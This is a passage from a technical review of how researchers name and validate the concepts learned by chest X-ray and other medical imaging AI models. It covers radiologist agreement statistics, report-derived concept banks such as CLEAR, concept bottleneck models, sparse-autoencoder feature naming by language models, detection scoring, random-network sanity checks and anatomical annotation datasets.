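| Reader A: interpretable | 30 | 5 |
| Reader A: uninterpretable | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 40 of 50 features, or 80%. Some of this agreement would occur even if each reader answered at random while calling the same number of features interpretable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Each reader calls 35 of the 50 features interpretable, which is 70%, so:

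- both say "interpretable" by chance: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both say "uninterpretable" by chance: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- chance agreement: pₑ = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58
- kappa: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

So the readers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. If reader A had accepted all 10 disputed features and reader B had rejected them all, kappa would have been slightly higher, at about 0.55.

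Selecting concepts by hand makes kappa harder to interpret. Suppose the team shows only clear features, and both readers accept 40 while each rejects a different five. The observed agreement is still 80%, but each reader now accepts 90% of the features, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. The readers may be just as careful as before, but the sample contains almost no features that both would reject. A team should therefore publish the whole table as well as kappa.

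Two readers can also agree that a feature is interpretable but give it different names. If they chose the same name for 18 of the 30 features they both judged interpretable, only 36% of the 50 features have an agreed name. Names that differ only in left or right need separate treatment, because X-rays are displayed with the patient's left on the viewer's right, which makes the sides easy to confuse.

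### Early studies with generated films

The first studies to ask radiologists about a chest X-ray model's concepts in this way used counterfactual images, which are generated versions of a radiograph in which one concept is stronger or weaker. Radiologists can compare the two versions directly instead of working out what ten different patients have in common. However, the generator may change other things at the same time, which would make the comparison less reliable.

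In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung and atelectasis in CheXpert films. They also trained a generator to redraw the films, using the classifier's output as one of its inputs. They then searched the generator's internal directions for those that changed the classifier's output most. The search took five minutes, while an earlier method that tested thousands of internal values one by one took 12 hours.

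Radiologists from the team's university hospital first listed the main features and possible secondary findings of each disease. The team took ten random films that the classifier had classified as healthy and altered each one along the three strongest directions for the disease. The radiologists then checked the altered films for the listed features and found most of the main ones.

Writing the list in advance kept the radiologists from adjusting their criteria to fit the images. But the list could leave out signs that nobody had thought of, and the study did not include weak or random directions for comparison. The radiologists knew which disease to look for, and the paper does not report how many there were, how experienced they were or how closely they agreed. The study therefore shows that some directions add recognisable signs of disease, but not how reliably a radiologist could name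 a direction without prompting.

The generated films also showed that the classifiers had learned to associate disease with pacemakers and age, which Atad and colleagues called relevant indicators. In one example, the generator added a pacemaker to a healthy film to make the classifier detect an enlarged heart. A pacemaker is more likely in a patient with heart disease, but it does not make the heart larger, so it is a shortcut for this diagnosis.

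Lang and colleagues used free descriptions instead of a checklist. They discarded the first 2,048 of their generator's 5,952 adjustable values because these tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining value by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, and kept those that often shifted the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction. The panel saw five animated examples of each attribute.

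For chest X-rays, a radiologist with 18 years' experience described the attribute first, and social scientists and specialists in how people use technology then added their notes. Every panel member reviewed all the notes independently before a group discussion. This order helps people who are unfamiliar with anatomy, but everyone else starts from one radiologist's description, so their agreement does not independently confirm the name.

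For a classifier that separated normal from abnormal chest films, the panel discussed three attributes:

- The left edge of the heart moved outwards, which the panel described as enlargement of the left ventricle.
- The upper mediastinum widened, or the bulge of the aorta became more prominent.
- The whole film became darker.

The panel considered the first two known signs of disease. It attributed the third to portable AP films, which vary more in exposure and usually come from sicker patients. The paper describes this third change inconsistently, as over-exposure in the results and underexposure in the abstract.

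The panel also examined a classifier that predicted whether patients had recorded their race as Black. Higher collarbones made this prediction less likely. Collarbones often appear higher on portable AP films, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these films because of their higher hospitalisation rates, which would have produced the opposite effect. In the dataset, however, AP films made up 68.9% of the films of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, which fits the classifier's behaviour. The panel still considered this explanation incomplete. Radiologists could easily describe the attribute as "collarbone position", but they needed information about the dataset that was not visible in the images to explain why it mattered.

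The panel recorded what changed separately from why the change might matter. This separation is useful, but "left ventricular enlargement" combines the two, since the film shows only that the border has moved. Lang and colleagues also report changes that experts could see in the animations but could not clearly describe or explain, so the attributes discussed in detail are the easier cases.

### CLEAR and its bank of 368,294 observations

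*CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*) takes its concepts from radiology reports, so each concept has a name from the start. The team trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 873,342 pairs of films and reports. A language model split the reports into short statements such as "mild cardiomegaly", which gave 368,294 different observations. Each observation serves as a concept, and its activation for a film is the cosine similarity between the film's vector and the observation's vector.

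A second language model represents each observation k as a vector eₖ of 4,096 numbers. Apart from any rescaling, CLEAR multiplies each of these vectors by the observation's activation sₖ and adds them up, and a linear classifier with weights w turns the sum into a diagnostic score:

score = w · (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …) = s₁(w · e₁) + s₂(w · e₂) + …

The value w · eₖ is the importance of observation k for the diagnosis. It depends on the observation's wording and the classifier's weights, and is the same for every film.

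During peer review, a referee pointed out that radiologists would still have to judge whether the concepts came from valid findings or from artefacts such as position markers and devices. The CLEAR team responded with a blinded study. Three board-certified radiologists, with 9, 10 and 15 years of experience, each rated the ten most important observations for 13 diagnostic labels, making 130 pairs of an observation and a label. The pairs appeared in random order, and the radiologists chose among three categories:

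| Category | Share of ratings |
|---|---:|
| Directly supports the diagnosis | 89.8% |
| A real finding, but not specific to the diagnosis | 10.2% |
| Artefact or shortcut | 0% |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.749. With ratings this uneven, chance alone would produce about 82% agreement, so a kappa of 0.749 means any two readers agreed on about 95% of the pairs.

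This study is better than the earlier ones because it had independent readers and published criteria, but its question was narrower than the referee's: the radiologists judged whether a sentence fitted a diagnosis. For example, they could confirm that "bilateral pleural effusions" supports a diagnosis of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but this does not show that the activation for that sentence rises when a film shows fluid. To check that, they would have had to compare the sentence with films on which its activation was high and films on which it was low. The CLEAR supplement shows the six highest-scoring films for each of several concepts, including pacemakers and enlarged hearts, but the top films for selected concepts have the weaknesses already described.

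The absence of artefacts is also less surprising given that all the observations come from reports, where radiologists seldom mention the letter in the corner of a film or the brightness of the image. If the image encoder responded to such a cue, CLEAR would have no observation that named it. The cue could raise the activation of whichever observations tended to accompany it in the training data, and these would look medically sound.

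The 130 pairs are also not independent. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so they receive similar importance, and a top-ten list can consist largely of paraphrases. The CLEAR supplement lists five versions of the statement that the heart is enlarged among the concepts the team selected for a separate concept bottleneck model. Three readers who agree on one version will probably agree on the others, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

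The same list contains statements about changes that a single film cannot show, such as "Small bilateral pleural effusions have worsened" and "Left apical pneumothorax resolved". Radiologists write such sentences after comparing a film with an earlier one, but CLEAR's image encoder receives one film at a time. The encoder may instead be responding to disease severity or signs of long treatment. A radiologist would recognise the sentence as a valid finding, but it cannot literally describe what the encoder detects.

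### The confounder that CLEAR exposed

Of the 40 non-specific ratings, 24 concerned enlarged cardiomediastinum, CheXpert's label for a widened outline of the heart and mediastinum. Only two of the label's ten most important observations described the mediastinum, and the other eight described atelectasis. The CLEAR team traced this to the training films, which came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Among them, atelectasis and fluid around the lung accounted for much of the difference between films with and without the label, so the classifier had learned to use real findings as a shortcut.

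In this example, the radiologists correctly called atelectasis non-specific because it is a real finding, so the study could report no shortcuts even though the classifier was using one. The rating scheme would have recorded the problem more clearly if it had separated whether a finding is real from whether it is relevant to the diagnosis.

The team then kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum and retrained the linear classifier. Its AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784, and the most important observations now described a widened mediastinum or an enlarged aorta. Naming the concepts thus led to a useful correction, but the change removed more than 319,000 observations at once, so it does not isolate the effect of atelectasis. The new AUROC was also well below the 0.896 that CheXzero, an older model, reached on this label without training on labelled films.

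CLEAR also examined pneumonia in a group of similar films on which the model made the most errors. It identified patterns in the supporting tissue of the lung and atelectasis in the lingula, a part of the left upper lobe, as confounders. Because these concepts are expressed in ordinary medical language, a radiologist can readily see why they might resemble pneumonia.

The referee also objected to the claim that each prediction was traceable to specific radiological observations, arguing that the link between an image and a sentence was a statistical similarity, with no evidence of cause or location. The authors agreed and changed the wording. In the published article, they describe predictions as sums of weighted contributions from observations, and acknowledge that the model does not verify that an observation matches a finding at a particular place in the X-ray.

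The names also depend on the language model that extracted them. Three board-certified radiologists checked 50 extracted observations against the reports they came from, and rated 97.3% as faithful and none as invented. This is reassuring, but with a sample of only 50, the true rate of invented observations could still be as high as about 6%, or some 22,000 entries in the full bank.

### Concepts that a radiologist chooses in advance

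In concept bottleneck models, a person chooses the concepts before training, so no one has to name them afterward. For *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), a consultant radiologist read a random sample of 100 reports on healthy and cancerous films and highlighted the phrases that would matter for a diagnosis. The team removed duplicates and irrelevant phrases, leaving 24 concepts for cancer and 4 for healthy films. They then searched the reports for these phrases, ignoring negated mentions, and used the results to train a model, later called ClinicXAI, on 2,374 films.

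The first version's highest-scoring concept captured only 27.3% of the concepts in the reports, and its top five captured 74.9%. The radiologist then grouped the 28 concepts into six: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung), irregular lung tissue, irregular mediastinum, and unremarkable. With these groups, the highest-scoring concept captured 97.1%.

Much of this increase could come from the change in scoring. The original list treated "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities" as different concepts, so the model could recognise the finding and still lose credit for choosing the wrong form. When a report contained two separate concepts, the top concept could earn only half the credit, and grouping makes such reports less common. Finally, half of the films were healthy, and most presumably needed only the answer "unremarkable".

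The model also diagnosed cancer better with the radiologist's groups than with the original phrases. When it used a decision tree for its second stage, its F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that were correct, rose from 0.757 to 0.942. The groups are also less specific, so an explanation such as "irregular lung tissue" is more likely to be correct than one that names the exact abnormality, but it gives the clinician less information.

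XpertXAI extended the method to six labels. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, report that one consultant provided the concepts in about 20 minutes. The final list has 17 concepts: five for lung cancer, four each for pneumonia and fluid around the lung, two for pneumothorax, and one each for an enlarged heart and a healthy film. The model shows its two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation.

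Some of these concepts repeat the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what the word means, and one of the concepts for pleural effusion is "effusion". ClinicXAI's original list included "lung cancer" as a concept. An explanation that uses them is easy to understand and usually agrees with the diagnosis, but it gives a clinician no separate evidence to check.

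A radiologist with more than ten years of experience evaluated XpertXAI's explanations for 60 films, 40 with cancer and 20 without, on a scale from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). All the explanations for healthy films and most of those for cancerous ones received the top score. The radiologist's main criticism was that the model sometimes confused masses with nodules. Heat maps from three common saliency methods mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

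The comparison favours XpertXAI in several ways. Heat maps and pairs of medical terms look different, so it is hard to hide from a reader which method produced an explanation. "Unremarkable" is an easy explanation to accept for a healthy film, while a heat map has to highlight something even when there is nothing to find. The paper also calls both the person who grouped the concepts and the person who scored the explanations its expert radiologist. If they were the same person, the high scores partly reflect a radiologist's agreement with their own vocabulary.

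In Rafferty and colleagues' XpertCausal, from May 2026, the radiologist had a larger role, refining the list of concepts and filling in the table that links all 11 to the six labels. Of the table's 66 entries, 10 are strong, 11 are weak and 45 are blank. Training can adjust the strength of the strong and weak links, but a blank entry stays at zero regardless of the data.

By contrast, the version that learned every link from data treated "unremarkable" as a consequence of pneumothorax (strength 0.463) and of suspected cancer (0.337), which makes little clinical sense. The radiologist's table prevented such links. The team also reports that XpertCausal's links match the table better, with an average strength of 0.727 for strong links and zero for blank ones. The model's design guarantees the zero, so it is not a finding.

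The network that predicts the 11 concepts detects some less reliably than others, even when their names are clear to clinicians. It reached an AUROC of 0.907 for "unremarkable" and 0.865 for "enlarged heart", but only 0.725 for "consolidation" and 0.730 for "irregular hilum or mediastinum". A clinician who reads "consolidation" in an explanation will therefore understand the term, but the network may have been wrong to report it.

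### Relying on a single expert

All three models depend on one radiologist's choices, and Rafferty and colleagues give several reasons for accepting this. In the ClinicXAI paper, they note that relying on a single expert is common in radiology AI research, and that the concepts come from existing reports, which should limit bias. For XpertXAI, they add that the findings associated with a disease are well known and easy for any expert to list. In the XpertCausal paper, they acknowledge the single expert as a limitation, but argue that the concepts are standard findings and that radiologists normally report films alone.

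These arguments are convincing for the basic vocabulary, since another radiologist would almost certainly include "enlarged heart" and "mass", and the phrases came from reports that other doctors had written. The arguments are weaker for how the phrases were grouped, because experts could reasonably disagree on whether "infection" is a visible finding or a diagnosis. They are weakest for the table of links, where the radiologist had to rate every pair as strong, weak or absent.

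The comparison with clinical practice also leaves out a difference in scale. A radiologist who misreads a film affects one patient's report, but XpertCausal uses radiologists' phrase lists to assign both the concepts and the diagnostic labels for all 40,083 films in its dataset, including the test set. If a list omits a common way of describing pneumonia, the training and test labels will have the same gap, which will not show up in the model's score.

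A second radiologist could check these choices by filling in the table without seeing the first version. Percentage agreement would again be misleading, because if both radiologists left 45 of the 66 entries blank, they would agree by chance on whether a link exists for about 57% of the pairs. Kappa would be the better measure. Their disagreements would show where the model depends on one person's opinion, and the team could train it with each version of the table to see whether the diagnoses change.

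If a consultant can list the concepts for six labels in 20 minutes, a second independent list would add little work compared with training and testing a model, which is a reason to collect one. Rafferty and colleagues plan to add more expert-defined relationships and to have radiologists formally evaluate whether XpertCausal's explanations are useful and trustworthy.

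## How reports and language models name concepts in the radiologist's place

Radiologists cannot name every concept in a large model. If a radiologist spent five minutes on each of the 49,152 features that *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* extracted from RAD-DINO, naming them all would take 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models propose the names, often from radiologists' reports on the same films, and then use language models to test those names. This lets them name every feature instead of a small sample. However, a pattern that the reports never mention is hard to name this way, and a test that relies on the same reports may not reveal that the name is wrong.

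### Naming features from reports

SAE-Rad, the system presented in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on RAD-DINO's whole-image vectors for 239,931 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was given the reports for the ten films with the highest activation, without the films, and asked to state what the feature detects.

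In the team's worked example, the first three reports describe an enlarged heart and a calcified or winding aorta. The fourth mentions only the enlarged heart, and the fifth mentions no abnormality in the heart or aorta. Claude has to decide whether the aorta belongs in the name and whether the fifth film is an exception. Claude can't settle this from the reports, because the fifth radiologist may have seen a slightly enlarged heart and not thought it worth mentioning.

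The team's instructions also shaped the names. Claude had to give a single, specific explanation, join its parts with "and", and avoid "or". These rules discourage vague answers, but they allow no correct name for a feature that responds to either pacemakers or chest drains. Claude also could not reject a feature as uninterpretable.

To report on a new film, SAE-Rad finds the features whose activation exceeds a threshold, and Claude combines their names into a paragraph of findings. The team scored these paragraphs with RadFact, which uses a language model to check whether the sentences in the generated report and the radiologist's report support each other. SAE-Rad scored 37.2 out of 100, compared with 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training film, so the names probably contain some correct information about the film. CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million films, scored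 36.9, and Microsoft's reporting model MAIRA-2 scored 50.4.

Adding features did not always help. In a comparison on 60 films, the RadFact score rose from 29.5 with 24,576 features to 33.8 with 49,152, then fell to 32.2 with 98,304. The team suggests that very fine features may be hard to describe because the reports lack the necessary detail. With so few films, the drop could also be due to chance.

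A radiologist at the British training grade ST3 then edited reports for ten films. Each film had one report from SAE-Rad, one from CheXagent and one copied from the most similar training film, and the radiologist did not know the source of each report. The radiologist changed or deleted 132 of the 165 sentences in these 30 reports, or 80%.

| Source of the reports | Sentences | Changed or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
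|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
| Copied from the most similar film | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |

With one reader and ten films, these differences are too small to rank the systems. The reader judged finished reports rather than feature names, so a wrong sentence could result from a wrong name, from a feature that was active on the wrong film, or from the way Claude combined the names. Correct sentences are also weak evidence that the names are right, since a statement such as "no pneumothorax" is true of most films.

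### Detection scoring

Detection scoring tests a feature's name directly. A language model receives the name and a set of new examples, and uses the name to predict which examples activate the feature. Researchers then compare its predictions with the real activations. A radiologist does much the same task when using a name to pick which of two films activates the feature, but a language model can do it for thousands of features.

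Bouzid and colleagues measured the result by F1, which depends on precision P (the share of "active" predictions that are correct) and recall R (the share of active examples that the scorer finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose 100 of 200 examples activate a feature, and the scorer predicts "active" for 90 of those 100 and for 60 of the other 100. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.72.

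Bouzid and colleagues took 0.5 as the score for guessing when half of the examples are active. This is correct for a scorer that says "active" at random half of the time, but other ways of answering give different scores:

| How the scorer answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Active" for a random half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "Active" for a random fifth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| "Active" for everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
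| "Active" for 30 of the 100 active examples and nothing else | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

A name so vague that it fits every example can therefore score 0.67, while one that is accurate but too narrow can score below 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 is safer because a scorer that ignores the examples averages at most 0.67 on a balanced set.

### The features of MAIRA-2

MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of a report from a film and text such as the reason for the examination. Bouzid and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 features on vectors from the middle of MAIRA-2's language model. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples and then scored the name on up to 200 examples from other patients. The team gave GPT-4o only text, with a placeholder for each film, because of doubts raised in earlier studies about how well GPT-4 models read chest X-rays.

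Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best names included an elevated half of the diaphragm, the placement or removal of a chest tube, and the use of the word "however". Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the names tended to be too general. Seventeen features shared one name, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50. The team also counted seven apparent repetitions among the names of the 61 features that scored above 0.85.

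The 1.8% looks low partly because Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature, while most earlier studies reported on a subset. The team also accidentally reversed the sizes of the autoencoder's nested groups, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

Scores based on text alone can be too low or too high. If a feature responds to something visible in the image that is missing from the text, GPT-4o cannot name it correctly or recognise when it is active. A score can be too high because MAIRA-2 processes words as well as images, and a feature may respond only to the words. The team kept an average of about 220 vectors per sample, of which at most three came from images. A feature named "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis" scored 0.88, but it may respond to the word "atelectasis" rather than to a collapsed lung on the film.

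The team also tried adding the findings section to each example as a description of the film. This did not increase the number of interpretable features, possibly because many examples already contained part of that section. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might write better names, but it still could not recover a visual pattern that the text leaves out.

### Naming features from images

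A model that accepts images can name a feature from the films themselves. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) did this for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest films and reports, using MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text. MedGemma received the films that most activated a feature and described what they shared, which could be a disease, a device or the patient's position. For detection scoring, it received the name with a balanced set of active and inactive films.

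Renzulli and colleagues found 21 different names for the autoencoder's features with an accuracy above 70%, where guessing gives 50%, but only two for MedCLIP's own neurons. The two counts are not directly comparable because the autoencoder had 8,192 features and MedCLIP has only 512 neurons, but a larger share of the features also scored high. Performance dropped when the team shuffled the names among the features, which suggests that the names fitted their own features better than random ones. Because the 21 names are the best of many attempts, some would probably score lower on new films.

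CT and MRI archives often have no reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* used MedGemma to name each feature from five images and data on their scan type, viewing direction, anatomy and patient. The team chose five images that differed as much as possible from one another, out of the 20 that activated the feature most. This makes MedGemma less likely to name the feature after a detail that only a few similar images share.

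A separate run of MedGemma then received the same five images and five descriptions, one of which was the feature's own. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3, a general image model, and for 70 of 100 from BiomedParse. Guessing would give 20. These results show that the descriptions fit their images, but the test was easier than detection scoring in several ways:

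- The judge saw the images that had produced the name, so the test does not show whether the name predicts activation on new ones.
- The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features. A judge can reject "sagittal MRI of the spine" for a set of abdominal CT images without knowing which organ the feature responds to.
- The team tested only the 100 features per model that scored highest for consistently showing the same few organs. The selected autoencoders had up to 8,192 features each.

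The scans came from a dataset of normal anatomy, so the study does not show how well MedGemma names signs of disease. No radiologist checked the names, and the team calls expert evaluation a key next step.

For CXR-LanIC, Tang and colleagues planned to have Claude 4.5 Sonnet name each of the roughly 5,000 selected patterns, using that pattern's top films and excerpts of their reports. They also planned to have radiologists assess the resulting explanations for 100 test cases. The team has sorted the patterns into broad categories, such as lungs (1,500 patterns), heart (800) and artefacts (500). A fair test of the planned names would have to leave out the reports, because the team also used report text to learn and select the patterns.

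### Choosing names from a vocabulary

Models that place images and text in the same vector space allow a cheaper method. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, applied it to three-dimensional CT scans of the abdomen, using a model called Merlin. They built a list of terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a public medical vocabulary, and had ChatGPT add synonyms. Merlin converted each term i into a vector eᵢ. For a feature with direction wⱼ, they chose the term with the highest cosine similarity:

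name of feature j = the term i that maximises (wⱼ · eᵢ) / (‖wⱼ‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

This takes little computation and needs no example images. But every feature gets the nearest term on the list, even when none fits, and if Merlin places an image pattern near the wrong words, the feature gets the wrong name.

To test the names, Haque and colleagues used MedGemma to compare the names of each scan's most active features with the patient's report and classify each name as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. Among the top 25 features, the median share of aligned names was about 0.30 to 0.35 on the MerlinPlus dataset and below 0.1 on AbdomenAtlas 3.0, where more than 0.8 were unaligned.

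Haque and colleagues attribute the lower result to differences in the reports' level of detail. They point out that radiologists often omit normal and secondary findings, so an unaligned name may describe something visible on the scan. This is a good reason not to treat every unaligned name as an error, but incorrect names would produce the same scores. The results barely changed when the team varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, which shows only that the scoring is repeatable. Shuffling the names among the features, as Renzulli and colleagues did, would show how much common medical terms align by chance. A radiologist could also check a sample of the scans for the unaligned findings.

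### What names drawn from reports miss

Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question, so they describe what is abnormal or what they were asked to look for. They may write that the lungs are clear and the heart is normal in size, but they rarely mention the liver's shadow or the height of a healthy diaphragm. If a feature responds to the liver, the reports for the ten films that activate it most strongly might share only "no pneumothorax" and "no pleural effusion", and a language model required to name the feature would probably call it "normal chest". An anatomical mask would be more useful, because annotators can outline the liver even when no radiologist mentioned it.

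Naming a concept from several reports helps with occasional omissions. In one example, SAE-Rad's description included a dialysis catheter that was visible on the film but missing from that film's report. The catheter could be named because other radiologists had mentioned such catheters in the reports used to name the concept. Using several reports does not help with structures that radiologists routinely leave out.

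Findings that often occur together cause a different problem. Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). Several of the 21 best names from Renzulli and colleagues include both findings. For example, "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" belong to different features. Each of these features may respond to the combination, to the heart alone or to the lungs alone. These names came from images, so the problem is not limited to names taken from reports.

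Detection scoring with randomly chosen inactive films may not reveal that a feature has been given the wrong name. Suppose a feature responds only to an enlarged heart, but a language model has named it "pulmonary oedema". The test set contains 100 active films, 80 of which also show oedema, and 100 inactive films, 5 of which show oedema. A scorer that detects oedema perfectly will label 80 of the active films and 5 of the inactive films as active. Its precision is 0.94 and its recall is 0.80, which gives the wrong name an F1 of 0.86.

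If the researchers instead choose 100 inactive films that all show oedema with a heart of normal size, precision falls to 80/180 = 0.44 and F1 to 0.57. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using such "hard" negative examples to find more interpretable features, but the examples are equally useful for rejecting wrong names. Finding them requires reliable labels for both oedema and heart size. The scorer also has to recognise the finding and tell left from right to test a name such as "right-sided pleural effusion".

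### Good names for untrained networks

A high naming score means less if features of an untrained network can also get one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models, with the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on copies with random parameters. Another language model named 100 features from each autoencoder. The scorer then received passages with some words marked and judged whether those words activate the feature.

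In many settings, the trained and random models earned similar scores, and the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in the later layers. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to name, even when the network has learned nothing.

The researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent input. Naming scores then fell nearly to chance. The names of the random models' features therefore seem to depend on regularities in the input, which an untrained network can pass on without learning them.

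*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison on one Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The trained model's features scored only slightly higher than the random model's for automated naming, but significantly higher on most tests that used labelled concepts, such as predicting a known category from a few features. The random model scored higher on one of the labelled tests, so these tests are fallible too.

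Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The names given to its features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder.

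This version was only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another, meaningful direction, and the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Their results show that a high average score does not require fully learned directions, but that learning when to activate a feature matters a lot for its name.

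These experiments used text, and an image network might behave differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* provides some evidence on image networks because it included an untrained copy of BiomedParse. The team scored how consistently a feature's top ten images showed the same few organs. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, the best features averaged 0.04 to 0.20 for the untrained network, 0.04 to 0.39 for the trained BiomedParse and 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3. Training raised BiomedParse's highest average, but the ranges for its two versions overlap. The team left the untrained network out of the naming test because its features lacked semantic structure, so the study does not show how many of them would have received convincing names.

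The studies of RAD-DINO, MAIRA-2 and MedCLIP did not report names for the features of untrained networks. An untrained network could have features that respond to a chest film's overall brightness, its view or a large white area. Because these properties are related to how ill the patient is, a language model working from reports could give the features plausible clinical names. Researchers could test this by running the same naming and scoring process on an untrained copy of the image network and comparing the full range of scores with the trained network's.

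## Where anatomical annotations come from, and how accurate they are

Anatomical annotations can cover structures that reports rarely mention, such as a healthy liver, but a person or a program has to draw them first. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that a radiologist needs 8 to 10 minutes to outline the anatomy on an ordinary chest film. At eight minutes each, outlining the 657,566 films in CheXmask, a public collection of heart and lung masks, would take about 88,000 hours. Researchers therefore use software for most organ outlines, while radiologists mainly mark disease.

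### Boxes around anatomical regions

The simplest annotation is a rectangular box. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021) provided boxes for 29 anatomical locations on 242,072 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The locations include the lungs and their zones, the heart, the aortic arch, the collarbones and the two halves of the diaphragm.

Later papers do not always explain where these boxes came from. *Anatomical grounding pre-training for medical phrase grounding* (2025), for example, trained a model on them and described their contents without mentioning that software had drawn them. According to Wu and colleagues, software drew nearly all of them, using an atlas, a reference image whose regions are already known and can be transferred to a new film. People worked on three small groups of films:

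- They checked or corrected the boxes on 1,071 films. Wu and colleagues used these to train a detection model, which then replaced automatic boxes that were missing or too small (about 7%).
- They annotated 303 films that lacked a box for a lung or the mediastinum.
- Four doctors checked 1,000 films from 500 patients, which became the "gold standard" for measuring accuracy.

Together these make up at most 2,374 films, or about 1% of the dataset. The boxes on the other 99% are automatic and unchecked.

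On the gold-standard films, the automatic boxes matched the final ones closely, with an average IoU of 0.983 for the right lung, 0.967 for the heart and 0.944 for the left half of the diaphragm. But the doctors started from the automatic boxes and changed only those they considered wrong, so a box they left alone counts as a perfect match. They corrected 9.7% of the heart boxes. If all the others scored exactly 1, the corrected ones must have averaged

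1 − (1 − 0.967) / 0.097 ≈ 0.66.

The same calculation gives about 0.50 for the left half of the diaphragm, where the doctors corrected 11.3% of the boxes. The doctors accepted most boxes, but the ones they corrected were often far off. Two doctors' boxes agreed closely, with an average IoU above 0.96 for every structure, though both doctors had started from the same automatic box.

Even a perfectly drawn bounding box contains tissue from outside the structure. An ellipse fills at most π/4, or 79%, of the smallest upright box around it, so at least a fifth of the box around a roughly elliptical heart is lung, diaphragm or other tissue. A concept that responds to the lung beside the heart could therefore be active inside the heart's box.

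### Heart and lung masks drawn by a model

A mask follows the shape of an organ more closely than a bounding box does. *CheXmask* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) provides masks of the left lung, right lung and heart for frontal films from five public collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The masks come from HybridGNet, a neural network that places a fixed set of points along each organ's contour, which is then filled in.

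HybridGNet was trained on 911 films with lung outlines, only 383 of which also had heart outlines. Its design favours anatomically plausible shapes, which prevents masks with holes or isolated patches. But it may also draw a smooth, convincing border where fluid has hidden the real one.

Gaggion and colleagues had two physicians with more than five years of experience check masks on 250 films, 50 from each collection. The team deliberately included films with fluid, consolidation or medical devices, which are harder to outline. The physicians moved any misplaced points, and the team compared the original and corrected masks using the Dice score, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas.

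For the lungs, the average Dice score ranged from 0.949 to 0.982 across the collections. For the heart, it ranged from 0.957 to 0.979 against one physician's corrections and from 0.912 to 0.948 against the other's. Both physicians corrected the same masks, so this gap comes from differences between them, which could be expected because a film does not show the heart's whole border. As with Chest ImaGenome, the scores are probably higher than they would have been against outlines drawn from scratch, because the physicians started from the model's masks.

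### Reverse classification accuracy

Checking 250 films leaves more than 657,000 masks that no physician has seen. Gaggion and colleagues estimated the quality of each one with reverse classification accuracy (RCA), which needs no correct mask for the film in question. It works as follows:

1. Take the film and its predicted mask, and treat the mask as if it were correct.
2. Align the film with a reference film that already has a trusted mask, first by moving the whole image and then by warping it locally.
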